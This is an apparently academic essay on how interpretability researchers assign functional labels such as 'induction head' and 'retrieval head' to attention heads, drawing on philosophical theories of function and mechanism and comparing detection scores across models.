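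A functional explanation of a neural network is more useful when it gives the parts simpler abilities than the whole and shows how their arrangement produces the whole's ability. Saying that a model can continue repeated text because it contains a head that continues repeated text explains little, because the head's supposed ability is the same as the model's. Explaining the circulatory system's noise by the heart's noise has the same problem. A better explanation is that one head marks positions and a later head matches the marks and copies. Neither head could continue a string alone, so the model's ability comes from how they are arranged. By this standard, the name "induction head" explains very little until someone spells out the steps.

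Components also acquire causal roles more easily in networks than in bodies. All the heads share one residual stream, so nearly every head makes some small difference to nearly every capacity, and a researcher who measures precisely enough will usually find it. The researcher must still decide whether that contribution belongs in an explanation of the capacity.

Cummins's definition also has trouble with failure. It requires a part to be able to do whatever its function is, so a heart too damaged to pump no longer has the function of pumping. A doctor would say that the heart still has that function and is failing at it. That judgment requires a standard that the damaged heart falls short of, which can't come from its present abilities.

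### Functions that come from a history

Wright defined a part's function by its history. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the debate, and *Functional explanation* sets out the article's central formula. The function of a part is $F$ if the part is there because it does $F$, and $F$ results from the part's being there. *Function and Teleology* applies the idea to windshield wipers, which are on cars because they remove water, and to hearts. Animals have hearts today because their ancestors' hearts pumped blood. The thumping of those hearts did not affect whether the ancestors survived, so thumping is a side effect.

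Cummins had argued that this sort of reasoning only works for things that somebody made on purpose. Suppose a piece of a ruined building fell onto a mosaic long ago, and the local people have told the time by its shadow for centuries. The stone may have the function of telling the time, but that doesn't explain how it got there. A heart can't pump until it exists, so its pumping can't explain its existence either. Defenders of Wright answer that a heart exists because earlier hearts pumped, which involves no backward causation. McClamrock's *Functional Analysis and Etiology* proposes combining the two approaches by adding a historical requirement to Cummins's analysis.

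Wright's formula also assigns functions too easily. The philosopher Christopher Boorse imagined a scientist who is knocked out by gas leaking from a laboratory hose before anyone can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, and the gas escapes because the leak is there, so the formula gives the leak the function of releasing gas. Neural networks contain something similar. In some networks, a neuron outputs zero whenever its input is negative. If the input is negative on every training text, training has no signal with which to adjust the neuron, and it usually keeps outputting zero. Its zero output is what keeps it from changing, so the formula would wrongly count outputting zero as its function.

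Millikan deals with such cases by making reproduction part of the definition. To have a proper function, an item must be a copy of earlier items that did $F$, and it must exist because they did $F$. Leaks fail this condition because they don't descend from earlier leaks. A device may also derive a proper function from the device that produced it, as a key does from a key-cutting machine. A key cut under bad conditions may have the wrong shape and open nothing, but it still has the function of opening the lock it was cut for, so this approach allows for malfunction.

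Defining functions by their history raises two problems. William Harvey worked out what the heart does in the seventeenth century, long before anyone had heard of natural selection, so people can discover functions without knowing where they came from. And if an engineer wrote a network by hand with the same weights as a trained one, the two would behave identically, but only the trained one would have functions that come from training. That difference is irrelevant to someone who wants to predict what the networks do. Neander (2017), in *Functional analysis and the species design*, argues that biologists nevertheless rely on a notion of normal function when they explain how bodies and brains operate, and that selected functions can serve as that notion even though the history of selection plays no causal role in the organism today. For example, a physiologist needs to know what a healthy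 heart does before describing what has gone wrong in a sick one.

Elhage's team described errors in which a head that helps to complete "keep in mind" and "keep at bay" also makes "keep in bay" more likely. On the causal-role view, this last effect is a side effect because no explanation of the model's ability to predict English would cite it. On the selected view, it is a side effect because it made predictions worse, so the head must have survived training in spite of it.

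### Does training select?

The selected view applies to a network only if training is relevantly like natural selection. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, treat it that way, saying that a history of selection can fix a function, whether that history is biological evolution or a learning process. They need this for a theory of representation, because an internal state can misrepresent something only if there is something it is supposed to represent. If a state has the function of tracking whether the subject of a sentence is singular, then registering "plural" for a singular subject is an error. Without that function, the state would merely have causes and effects.

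The mathematics of training supports them up to a point. Training runs the model on some text and measures the loss, which is large when the model gave the real next token a low probability. It then works out, for every weight, how the loss would change if that weight changed slightly, and moves all the weights a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. This procedure is called gradient descent. For a head's output matrix, one basic step is

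$$\Delta W_O = -\eta \sum_i g_i\, z_i^T, \qquad z_i = \sum_j A_{ij} v_j$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $z_i$ is the mixture of value vectors that the head has gathered at position $i$, and $g_i$ is the direction in which a small addition to the head's output at that position would raise the loss fastest. Because of the minus sign, when the head next gathers a similar mixture, it writes more of what would have lowered the loss. An effect that doesn't change the loss doesn't change $g_i$, so it has no influence on the weights. The distinction between pumping and thumping therefore applies to a head's effects, since only some of them shape the head.

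Training differs from evolution, however. GPT-2 Small has the same 144 heads throughout training. No head is removed or reproduced, so nothing meets Millikan's requirement of copying, unless one counts the head after each training step as a copy of the head before it. In evolution, variants arise and the successful ones spread, whereas gradient descent calculates what a small change would do and then makes the change, without first testing a population of alternatives. One could say that a new feature of a head appears because of the effect it would have, which is closer to design than to selection.

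Heads compete in a limited sense. Once one head has corrected a certain error, the gradient from that error shrinks, so training pushes other heads less toward the same correction. Training also takes many steps, and what a head already does affects whether later steps preserve it. Many training runs use weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, so a useful pattern of weights lasts only if the gradient keeps rebuilding it. Justin Garson's *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* (2017) argues that something can gain a function by being kept as well as by being copied, and gives the connections between brain cells as an example. Garson requires the competing items to belong to a population, so that hard rocks that outlast soft ones on a beach don't count as having functions. It is debatable whether the heads of one model are a population in this sense, but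 they are more like one than the rocks are.

Millikan's account of derived functions gives another way to assign a function to a component. People built the training procedure to produce good predictors, and the procedure produced each attention head, so a head may inherit the function of helping to predict the next token. But every head in the model would inherit that same function. Calling one a "copy-suppression head" makes a more specific claim, that the head lowered the loss by suppressing copying.

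On balance, training seems enough like selection for it to make sense to ask what a head was selected for, but the question is hard to answer for a given head. Some of what a head does may be left over from its random starting weights, and the reason training preserves it may change. Millière and Buckner describe a dispute in which Butlin doubts that next-token prediction could give a model's states functions that concern the world beyond text. Mollo and Millière reply that later training on human preferences can do so, because it favours states that contribute to factually accurate answers. If they are right, a head that formed because it helped to predict web pages might survive the later training for another reason.

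Head 10.7 is a good test case because McDougall's team left open whether such heads form partly because they curb overconfidence, and not just because they suppress copying. This is a question about selected function, and experiments on the finished model can't settle it, since both effects are present there. With saved copies of the model from different points in training, a researcher could calculate which passages contributed most to the changes in the head's weights, and check whether the model had wrongly expected a repeated word in most of them. One could also train a new model on text in which repeating a recent word is rarely a mistake, and see whether such a head forms. If it didn't, that would tie the head to this kind of mistake, though reducing overconfidence might still be part of the benefit. Continuing to train the old model on the altered text would test what keeps the head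 in place. If the gradient preserves the head only because it suppresses copying, the head should fade or change.

Researchers rarely have evidence of this kind when they first assign a label, so it is safer to read the label as a claim about a component's causal role in the trained model. Any statement that the model developed a head "in order to" do something is a further hypothesis.

### Which parts to pick

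Causal roles belong to parts, so someone has to decide what the parts are. The philosophers who have thought most about this call themselves new mechanists. *Thinking about Mechanisms* (Machamer, Darden and Craver, 2000) describes a mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they regularly produce a change from a starting condition to a finishing one. On this view, explaining a phenomenon means showing how the mechanism produces it. The name "mechanistic interpretability" fits this tradition, and in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) agree with earlier writers that the field seeks mechanistic explanations of this sort.

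Craver proposed a test, called mutual manipulability, for whether a part belongs to a mechanism. A part is a component if intervening on it can change the behaviour of the whole, and intervening on the behaviour of the whole can change what the part does. For an induction head, an experimenter would suppress the head and check whether the model gets worse at continuing repeated text, then give the model repeated text and check whether the head starts attending to the token after the current token's earlier occurrence. Testing in both directions has some value because it would exclude a component that the model needs for everything but that does the same thing whether or not the text repeats.

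Franklin-Hall (2016), in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints*, shows how permissive Craver's test is. A neuron releases chemical signals at one end when it receives them at the other. The textbook explanation cites channels in the cell's membrane that open in turn and let charged particles in. Franklin-Hall offers a rival explanation that divides the neuron into four equal chunks. The incoming signal changes the first chunk, which changes the second, and so on until the last chunk releases its chemicals. This explanation is true and describes causes, but it is useless. Each chunk still passes Craver's test, because interfering with the chunk changes what the neuron does, and stimulating the neuron changes what the chunk does.

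One can divide GPT-2 Small's twelve layers into four blocks of three. Disabling a block damages the model's ability to continue repeated text, and repeated text changes what the block computes. By the mutual manipulability criterion, each block is therefore a component of the mechanism for continuing repeated text, but calling one an "induction block" wouldn't be very informative.

Craver has other requirements for good parts, and the most promising is that a part should have a stable cluster of properties, an idea close to Boyd's account of kinds. Franklin-Hall finds it hard to say how stable the cluster must be. Any chunk of a neuron has some stable properties, so a weak requirement excludes nothing. Requiring the greatest possible stability would favour the particles of physics over cell membranes, the opposite of what the new mechanists want. Franklin-Hall also tries an intermediate version,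 in which a part's relevant properties must be at least as stable as the behaviour they explain. The quarter-neuron meets this requirement too, because its only relevant property is its ability to transmit the signal, which it can keep through many other changes.

Franklin-Hall objects that using whatever parts scientists already accept, instead of finding a principle for choosing them, only reports what scientists do without explaining why it works. The objection is important for attention heads, which are accepted as parts largely because of the architecture. Designers set the number of heads in each layer before training. Each head computes its own attention pattern, so the division is real in that respect, but nothing in training requires one job to fit into one head.

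Williams and colleagues doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network. They recommend judging a division by how well it supports causal understanding, prediction and intervention, and they expect the best choice to depend on whether the goal is to control outputs, understand how a model generalises or detect deception. This is a reasonable response to Franklin-Hall, though it means giving up on a general rule. It still gives a reason to reject the three-layer blocks, which would be a poor choice for almost any purpose.

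### What happened when neuroscientists named brain areas

Kästner and Crook, in *Explaining AI Through Mechanistic Interpretability*, advise researchers to study complex trained networks as biologists study organisms, by breaking a behaviour into sub-functions, assigning each one to a part, and checking the assignment by experiment. Their example is CLIP, a model that matches images with text. A paper label reading "phone" attached to an apple could make CLIP classify the apple as a phone. Ordinary reliability tests had not revealed this error, but researchers could explain it once they found neurons that respond both to pictures of a thing and to its written name.

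Neuroscientists have long followed this method but still disagree about how to name brain areas. Cathy Price and Karl Friston describe the difficulty in *Functional Ontologies for Cognition* (2005). Part of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, responds when people read, and some researchers call it the "visual word form area". It also responds when people name pictures or read Braille by touch. One area contributes to many tasks, and each task draws on many areas. Price and Friston suggest looking for a more abstract description that covers everything an area does, and for this one they propose "sensorimotor integration".

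A broader name can be an improvement. When McDougall's team replaced "negative name mover" with "copy suppression" for head 10.7, the new label covered more of the head's behaviour and could still be used to make definite predictions. But a name can also be too broad to distinguish one component from another. "Sensorimotor integration" might describe much of the brain, and "helps to predict the next token" describes every head in a language model.

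Michael Anderson's *Neural Reuse* (2010) gives a reason to expect many-to-many mappings. It argues that existing circuits keep acquiring new uses through evolution and development, often without losing the old ones. In a review of 1,469 brain-imaging experiments covering eleven kinds of task, a typical region of the cortex was active in nine of the eleven kinds. A circuit may perform the same local operation in each task. If so, researchers should name a region after that operation, and the tasks in which the region is active are only indirect evidence of what the operation is.

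Daniel Burnston doubts that a brain area always performs a single operation. *A Contextualist Approach to Functional Localization in the Brain* (2016) uses the visual area MT as its main example. Textbooks describe MT as the area for motion because its cells respond to things moving in particular directions. But many of the same cells also respond to depth, and when experimenters stimulated MT electrically, monkeys changed their judgements of how far away things were. Burnston concludes that what MT does varies with the context, and that a statement of its function should include the context in which it holds. Such a label is less useful than people want, because an observation in one context does not automatically carry over to another.

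In *The Brain's Heterogeneous Functional Landscape* (2015), Joseph McCaffrey argued that neither a search for one abstract function nor a context-sensitive approach would work for every brain area. Organs and genes can have several functions in different ways, and McCaffrey thinks brain areas can too. Some may perform one operation that serves many tasks, while others may perform different operations at different times, so they need to be mapped in different ways. The same approach seems right for attention heads. Nothing about a transformer guarantees that every head has a single describable operation, or that none does, so researchers have to find out whether each head has one.

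All these writers assume that the standard experiments reveal something about function. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested this assumption on a system that people already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated the MOS 6502, a chip used in early home computers and game consoles, and had it run three video games. They then disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time. Nearly half of these changes stopped all three games, nearly half made no difference, and some of the rest stopped only one game. Each transistor is a simple switch that helps with basic operations such as addition, and one game happened to need certain operations that the others did not. A neuroscientist with these results might wrongly conclude that the chip has "Donkey Kong transistors".

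The comparison with language models is imperfect because engineers designed the chip to run any program. A transistor that served only one game would be very surprising, whereas training could well produce a head that specialises in one sort of text. But a head that matters for only one task in an experiment may still be doing something general that the other tasks did not require.

### Mattering and doing

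In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) distinguish causal relevance from causal role. A component is causally relevant to a behaviour if changing the component changes the behaviour. Its causal role is what it does to bring the behaviour about. The result of an intervention can establish that a component is relevant and still be compatible with several accounts of its role.

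When experimenters suddenly silence one song region in a zebra finch's brain, the bird's singing breaks down at once. When they destroy the region permanently, the singing suffers for a while and then recovers. The sudden silencing disturbs other circuits further along, so the immediate breakdown does not show that the region itself produces the song. A comparable complication arises in language models, where later components compensate for a missing one by an amount that varies from one input to another. The experimenter therefore measures the effect of the missing part combined with the response of everything else.

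To learn what a component does, and not only that it matters, Hu and colleagues recommend stating the operation it supposedly performs and working out what else would follow. The researcher should predict where and when an effect will appear, which later quantities in the network will change and how, and which will stay roughly the same. Suppose that removing a head makes a model much worse at continuing repeats. The head might copy the next token itself, send a signal to a later head that does the copying, or supply a constant background that later layers rely on for all text. Any of these would explain the result. If the head supplies only a constant background, replacing its output with its average should restore the behaviour. If it works entirely through a later head, holding the later head's input fixed should remove the effect. If it copies the token itself, it should still raise the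 logit of the token it attends to when the experimenter swaps in a different token.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, reach a related conclusion from a theory of explanation. They call an explanation behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the model, and explanatorily faithful if it also matches the steps in between. One measures explanatory faithfulness on a set of texts by comparing the activations that the explanation predicts at each layer with the model's real activations. "This head continues repeated strings" predicts no intermediate activations, so it can't be tested this way until someone adds the steps. With the steps added, the matching head and the pointer head need different explanations, even where their outputs agree.

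Ayonrinde and Jaburi also exclude explanations by purpose from mechanistic interpretability. They call "the heart is for pumping blood" a telic explanation and contrast it with a causal-mechanistic one, which traces the chain of events from cause to effect. This fits the causal-role reading of labels better than the reading based on selection. They accept, as Cummins and Craver do in their own ways, that the explainer's interests matter. How precise an explanation has to be depends on whether someone wants to make a crude change to a model or to guarantee that it is safe.

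Even a correct list of causal roles leaves out how the parts depend on one another, which Hu and colleagues treat as a further question. They describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a planned movement during a short wait. Cells on both sides of a motor area at the front of the brain keep up a pattern of activity during the wait. When experimenters briefly silenced one side, its pattern quickly recovered, but when they silenced both, the pattern had not recovered by the end of the wait. Each side could evidently hold the plan and restore it to the other, which no experiment on one side alone would have revealed. Similarly, if a head has two backups, removing the three heads one at a time might suggest that none of them contributes to repetition, and only removing them together would show that all three do.

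## What detection scores measure

A large model has a thousand or more heads, and removing them one at a time and in groups takes a lot of computing. Researchers therefore usually start with a detection score, which they can compute for every head by running the model on some test text. They often label heads based on this score alone. There are several scores for induction heads and several for retrieval heads, and scores for the same label don't always pick out the same heads.

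### Two definitions of an induction head

Elhage and colleagues found induction heads by taking apart a transformer with two layers of attention heads and no MLP blocks. The matching head uses the two-head mechanism they described. In the text "fig cart moon fig", a first-layer head marks "cart" as preceded by "fig" and "moon" as preceded by "cart". At the final "fig", a second-layer head attends to the token marked as preceded by "fig" and copies that token, "cart". If the current token hasn't appeared earlier in the text, the second head attends to the start of the text and contributes nothing.

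The team checked this account against the weights. A matrix only scales certain directions, and the eigenvalue for such a direction is positive if the matrix preserves the direction and negative if it reverses it. A matrix that copies tokens should have mostly positive eigenvalues, since each input token should raise its own logit. A matrix that matches a token to itself should also have mostly positive eigenvalues. All the induction heads were at the positive extreme for both matrices. The account could have failed this test even though the team had first noticed these heads because of their strong connections to the first-layer head, since a strong connection can be negative as easily as positive.

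Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by what the heads do when random tokens repeat, because they wanted to study much larger models with MLP blocks, in which analysing the weights is far more complicated. Suppose the input is "fig cart moon fig cart moon". At the second "fig", an induction head should attend to the first "cart". At the second "cart" it should attend to the first "moon", and at the second "moon" to the second "fig", which is what followed "moon" the first time. If a head puts 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 of its attention on those three tokens, its prefix-matching score is their average, 0.8. The definition also requires copying, which means the head's output raises the logit of whichever token it attends to.

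Neither half depends on how the head found the right token, so the pointer head would pass as easily as the matching head. A pointer head is also plausible, because Elhage's team pointed out that models that keep position information in the residual stream can use a second algorithm of this sort. They called their own two-head mechanism the minimal way to make an induction head. Some other two-layer models develop a first-layer head that attends a little further back, presumably so that later heads can match two tokens in a row. On a long random passage, a head that requires a two-token match would do worse than a one-token matcher only at the first token of the first repeat, which would hardly change its average score.

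### From the mechanism to the score and back

A head that works by the two-head mechanism should get high scores, but a head with high scores may work in some other way. People who use the name often overlook this. A typical introduction explains induction heads by the two-head mechanism and then adds that they may account for most in-context learning in large models. The second claim is a hypothesis about heads that Olsson's team identified by their behaviour. Someone who reads both claims together will probably conclude that researchers have traced the two-head mechanism in large models, but researchers can't trace a mechanism with a detection score.

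The slide also occurs in research papers. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) computes prefix-matching scores "as a proxy for mechanistically identifying induction heads". *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data* (2022) treats the same score as a measure of mechanistic structure, as opposed to the behaviour of copying. Its results show that repeated data can affect the score and copying differently. The study trained models on data in which some of the text recurred many times. This harmed copying more than general ability at every level of repetition tested, but it did disproportionate harm to prefix matching only when the repeated share was low. With 3% repeated tokens, prefix matching was as poor as in a model half the size, while general prediction was only as poor as in a model about 13% smaller.

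Researchers also measure each half of the definition in different ways. *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) scores attention on repeated random tokens but computes its copying score from the eigenvalues of the weights, and an ideal head gets 1 on both. *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* drops the copying half and averages its score over five sequences, each a block of 50 random tokens repeated four times, with the most common and rarest tokens excluded. In *causal scrubbing results on induction heads*, the experimenters looked at how the second-layer heads of a small model attended on ordinary text and picked the ones with the right pattern. All three are reasonable ways to find candidates, but a head could pass one and fail another, and it would be called an "induction head" whichever one it passed.

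A high score on repeated random tokens may also misrepresent what a head does in ordinary text. Random tokens have no grammar, topic or meaning, so continuing the repeat is almost the only useful thing a head can do with the earlier tokens. A head that does something more complicated in ordinary text might fall back on copying here.

Olsson's team found heads that fit this description. When the same sentence appeared in several languages, some heads with high scores attended to the word that came next in the translation, even where the languages ordered adjectives and nouns differently. Nobody could have predicted this from the heads' behaviour on random tokens. The team saw it as a looser kind of induction, with matching by meaning instead of by identity. They may be right, but the evidence for this comes from the translations.

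In GPT-2 Small, for example, the induction heads 5.5 and 6.9 and the name movers 9.6 and 9.9 are all in the top tenth of the model's heads for both prefix matching and copying. All four are therefore induction heads by the behavioural definition, although the name movers have a different role from the other two in the "Mary and John" task. The scores can also miss heads that rely on earlier text. In preliminary tests on the same model, experimenters replaced the distant part of the text with unrelated material and found heads that depended heavily on the distant text but had low induction scores. The function of those heads is unclear.

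The behavioural definition is still reasonable. It is clear, anyone can apply it to a new model, and it specifies exactly what a head must do on one kind of text. Problems arise when people treat a high score as evidence of a particular mechanism, or of what the head does on other kinds of text.

### Retrieval scores based on attention

The original score for retrieval heads comes from the hidden-sentence test, which researchers call needle-in-a-haystack. The hidden sentence is the needle. Wu and colleagues gave a head credit for a token if three things were true at the moment the model produced that token. The token had to be part of the needle, it had to receive more of the head's attention than any other token in the input, and it had to be the same as the token the model was producing. If $k$ is the set of tokens in the needle and $g_h$ is the set of tokens for which head $h$ gets credit,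 then

$$\text{retrieval score of } h = \frac{|g_h \cap k|}{|k|}$$

A head that gets credit for nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. The experiment used three needles, each planted at ten depths in documents of twenty different lengths, for about 600 tests per model. A head counted as a retrieval head if its average score was above 0.1. The needles contained information the model could not have learned from training, so a correct answer had to come from the document.

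The score does not measure what the head writes. A head can attend to "sandwich" just as the model produces "sandwich" without having helped to produce it. A copy-suppression head attends to such words too, but makes them less likely. If the model repeated the word anyway, that head would score as high as one that had helped retrieve it. Wu's team also removed the high-scoring heads as a group, which is much better evidence that the group as a whole helps, but the score itself would not exclude a copy-suppression head.

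People now use the score to decide which parts of a model to change. *From Interpretability to Performance* (2026) restates the copy-and-paste criterion and uses it to select heads to optimise for long documents. A flawed criterion could therefore direct the training at the wrong heads.

*Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* proposes to measure attention from the question instead of from the answer. For a question with tokens $q$ and a passage $d$ that contains the relevant information, a head's score is

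$$\frac{1}{|q|} \sum_{i \in q} \sum_{j \in d} A_{ij}$$

where $A_{ij}$ is the attention from position $i$ to position $j$. If a question has three tokens, and a head gives the right passage 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 of its attention from those tokens, the score is 0.3. The head need not single out any particular word. The researcher doesn't need to know the answer either, only which passage contains it. The experimenters computed the score on 70 questions about long conversation histories, which are closer to real use than a sentence about sandwiches in the middle of someone's essays.

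In Llama-3.1-8B, the top 32 heads by this score and the top 32 by the older one had only eight heads in common, while the top 64 had 32 in common. The model has 1,024 heads, so two random lists of 32 would share about one. The scores are therefore related, but they overlap less among the heads that each ranks highest. The experimenters then removed each list of 32 and ran the needle test. Without the query-focused heads the model failed almost completely, while removing the older score's heads did much less damage. Although the older score selects its heads on the needle test itself, it was not the best way, at least in this model, to find the heads that the test depends on.

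The query-focused score still uses attention alone, so it can't separate heads that promote the answer from heads that suppress it.

### A retrieval score that includes what the head writes

In *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026) aim to fix a limitation of the copy-and-paste criterion, which credits a head only when the token it attends to is the token the model produces. In their example, a needle connects a character called Yuki with the Eiffel Tower. The answer to a literal question is "Eiffel Tower", which the model can read directly from the needle. The answer to another question is "Yuki", which the model has to work out from what the needle means. A head might help by attending to "Eiffel Tower" and writing something that makes "Yuki" more likely, but it would get no credit under the copy-and-paste criterion.

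Their score starts from the expression for what a head adds to the residual stream at position $i$ on account of source position $j$, which is $A_{ij} W_O v_j$. The final matrix of the model has a row $u_y$ for each token $y$ in the vocabulary, and multiplying the stream by that row gives $y$'s logit. So if $y$ is the correct answer token, the head's contribution from position $j$ is

$$\phi_j = u_y^T \left( A_{ij}\, W_O\, v_j \right)$$

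In the paper's illustration, one head places 0.30 of its attention on "Eiffel Tower" but writes nothing relevant to "Yuki", so its $\phi$ is about zero. Another head places only 0.08 of its attention there, but its $\phi$ is 1.3. Selecting heads by an attention-based score would therefore pick the wrong one.

A head might also raise the logit of "Yuki" wherever it looks, perhaps because it favours names in general. To exclude such heads, the method compares the needle with the rest of the text. If the needle occupies a set of positions $N$ in a text of $T$ tokens, the score at one step of the answer is

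$$\sum_{j \in N} \phi_j \;-\; \frac{|N|}{T - |N|} \sum_{j \notin N} \phi_j$$

and the head's overall score is the average over all steps at which the model produces a correct answer token. The fraction scales the rest of the text down to the length of the needle. Suppose a 12-token needle sits in a text of 3,000 tokens, and a head adds 4.7 to the answer's logit from the needle and 58.3 from everywhere else. The second figure shrinks to 0.23 after scaling, so the score is about 4.5. Without the scaling, the head would seem to get most of its effect from irrelevant text.

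Gema and colleagues tested the score by removing the heads it ranked highest and asking questions that required more than literal copying. They removed a head by fixing the vector it searches with at its average, so that its attention no longer depended on the content of the text. They graded answers by word overlap with the correct answer. On Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, the intact model scored 0.401, and removing the top 50 heads lowered this to 0.000. When they removed the top 50 heads by the older score, computed on the ordinary needle test, the model still scored 0.292. When they computed the older score on the new questions and removed its top heads, the model scored 0.337. The older score hardly works on such questions, since the best head's average drops from 0.97 on literal questions to 0.03.

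The method selects heads that raise the logit of the right answer, so removing them must lower it, and this outcome may have been guaranteed. To check, the team removed the 50 heads with the most negative scores, which also contribute heavily to the answer's logit, but mostly because of text outside the needle. After this removal, the model answered about as well as before.

It is less clear how much of the improvement comes from measuring what heads write. The team tested a simpler score that kept the comparison between the needle and the rest of the text but replaced $\phi$ with plain attention. On Qwen3-8B, removing the top 50 heads by this score left 0.148, so better use of attention alone accounts for a good part of the gain over the older method. On Qwen3-32B the full score was again clearly better, with removal leaving 0.077, against 0.346 for the attention score. The two were about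 equal on Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. On Gemma-3-27B the attention score did better, and removing 20 heads left 0.118, against 0.369 for the full score. Correcting for the effect of later layers closed much of this gap when the team removed many heads, but it made the choice of the very top heads worse, so the reversal on Gemma remains partly unexplained.

The ranking also depends on the test. When the team tested six models on two other long-text benchmarks, removing the new score's heads did the most damage in six of the twelve comparisons. On questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs, the older score's heads mattered more in both Gemma models and in OLMo, perhaps because such questions also involve a good deal of literal copying. The new score is better at finding heads that transform what they read, but that doesn't make its heads the only true retrieval heads.

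A score based on what a head writes can miss heads that act through other heads, because the formula treats each head's output as if it went straight to the logits. Head 5.5 in the "Mary and John" task affects the answer this way, and a head like it could get a low score however much the answer depended on it. Gema's team compared their ranking with activation patching on two models. They took a text without a usable needle, restored one head's activation from the normal text, and measured how far the right answer recovered. The top ten heads by this measure and the top ten by their own score had only two heads in common on Qwen3-8B, and three on Gemma-3-12B. They conclude that their list describes a group of heads that matter together, and that one shouldn't assume each head on it is important by itself. Calling a single head a "retrieval head" suggests a stronger claim than this.

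### Small choices that change the list

It would be less worrying if only very different scores disagreed, but apparently minor variations also change which heads get the label.

The copy-and-paste criterion requires following the model token by token as it writes an answer. A common shortcut is to check only whether the head's most-attended token lies anywhere in the needle at the position where the answer begins. Bayram (2026), in *Does Rope Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, compared this shortcut with a stricter score, computed by feeding the model the correct answer and measuring attention from each answer token back to the needle. The needle contained a secret passphrase of five random characters. In OLMo-2-7B, the rank correlation between the two scores was 0.54 (1 means they rank the heads identically, and 0 means the rankings are unrelated). Of the heads listed under either score,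 47% were listed under both. In Qwen2.5-7B, 22% were.

Some conclusions hold despite this disagreement. Bayram removed the 87 heads that the shortcut found in OLMo-2-7B, and the model went from always recalling the passphrase to never recalling it, while removing 87 random heads had no effect. The result of the study's main comparison between retrieval heads and other heads was also the same under both scores. But in Mistral-7B the choice of score mattered a great deal. Blanking part of the position information in half of the shortcut's heads reduced recall only moderately, and doing the same to supposedly unrelated heads also did considerable damage, so retrieval seemed to be spread over many heads. With heads chosen by the stricter score, blanking them eliminated recall and blanking the comparison heads made no difference, so the apparent spread had come from choosing the wrong heads.

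The most systematic test concerns models that take in pictures as well as text. Researchers look in these models for "visual heads", which attend to the part of an image that a question is about. In *What Do Visual-Head Discovery Scores Actually Find?*, Kadir and Sonntag (2026) varied three choices that go into such a score. The question either asked about a numbered panel in a strip of pictures or named an object to find. The pictures were either comics or photographs. They read attention from the last token of the prompt, the question tokens, or the answer tokens. The combinations give twelve scores, all of which rank heads by how much they attend to the right part of the picture.

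They computed each score on Qwen3-VL-8B and kept the top 100 heads. Two random halves of the same data gave lists that shared 96 to 99 heads. When the pictures changed from comics to photographs, a typical pair of lists shared 84 heads. Changing the type of question reduced the overlap to 55, and changing which tokens they read attention from reduced it to 49. Repeating one procedure on fresh data will therefore give nearly the same list. This shows that the procedure is stable, but a researcher may well conclude that the class is real, even though another procedure that fits the name equally well would have given a list that was half different.

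The lists also differed in how much their heads contributed to the model's performance. Kadir and Sonntag stopped the heads on each list from attending to the image and measured the effect on multiple-choice questions about photographs. Blocking any of the four lists found from attention at the question's tokens hurt performance more than blocking any of 20 random sets of heads from the same layers. None of the lists found from attention at the prompt's last token had this effect. Kadir and Sonntag also tried to steer the model's answer by forcing the heads to attend to a chosen region, but none of the twelve lists did better than random heads from the same layers. Results for single random sets varied so widely in this steering test that comparing a list with just one of them, as earlier studies did, could have made almost any list look special or useless.

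Park, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads Meet Vision*, observed that most published scores depend on three choices. These are which tokens to read attention from, whether to count the total attention on the target or only whether the target gets the most, and how to combine results over many examples. They tested all eight combinations of the usual options and judged each by how much accuracy fell when they disabled its top heads. Only the first choice mattered much, and attention from the model's output tokens gave clearly better results than attention from the prompt. By contrast, in Kadir and Sonntag's test with photographs and named objects, the heads found from output tokens had almost no effect on necessity (0.010), while those found from the question's tokens had a much larger effect (0.126).

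The difference between the tasks may explain the conflict. Park's team asked models to write the coordinates of a box around an object, which probably requires them to use the image while writing. A multiple-choice answer is a single letter, so the model may have already extracted the information it needs from the image by the time it answers. If so, each team found heads that matter for its own task, and "visual retrieval head" is too broad a name for either set.

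Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Broader Look into MLLM's Retrieval Heads*, offer some support for this reading. They tested models that handle sound and video by hiding a six-digit number in a long video, either spoken on the soundtrack or shown on a banner for one second. Between 69% and 83% of the top heads were the same in both conditions. The overlap was smaller when they compared the heads for finding spoken digits with those for finding a natural image. So the heads depended more on what kind of thing the model had to find than on whether it heard or saw it. This is some evidence that the label reflects a real similarity, although that similarity may be narrower than "retrieval".

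### From a score to a class

Detection scores usually vary smoothly from head to head, but a label either applies or doesn't, so someone has to choose a cut-off. The choice would be harmless if the heads fell into two groups with a clear gap between them, because any cut-off in the gap would give the same class. Something like this happened in the two-layer model that Elhage's team studied, where the induction heads all sat in one corner of the plot. Boyd would regard that as a promising sign, since several properties occurred together.

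The pattern is different in larger models. In the models that Wu's team tested, between 45% and 73% of heads had a retrieval score of exactly zero, another 25% to 52% scored between zero and 0.1, and only 3% to 6% scored above 0.1. The heads at the top do differ from those at zero, but many heads do a little copying, and there is no reason in these figures to treat 0.1 as the point where retrieval begins. A head that scores 0.11 is more like one that scores 0.09 than one that scores 0.9, yet the label groups it with the 0.9 head. Similarly, *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning* reports that about 3% of the heads in Llama-3-8B have prefix-matching scores of at least 0.3, with the highest reaching 0.98. A head in that range might spend most of its attention on something else, or almost none of it.

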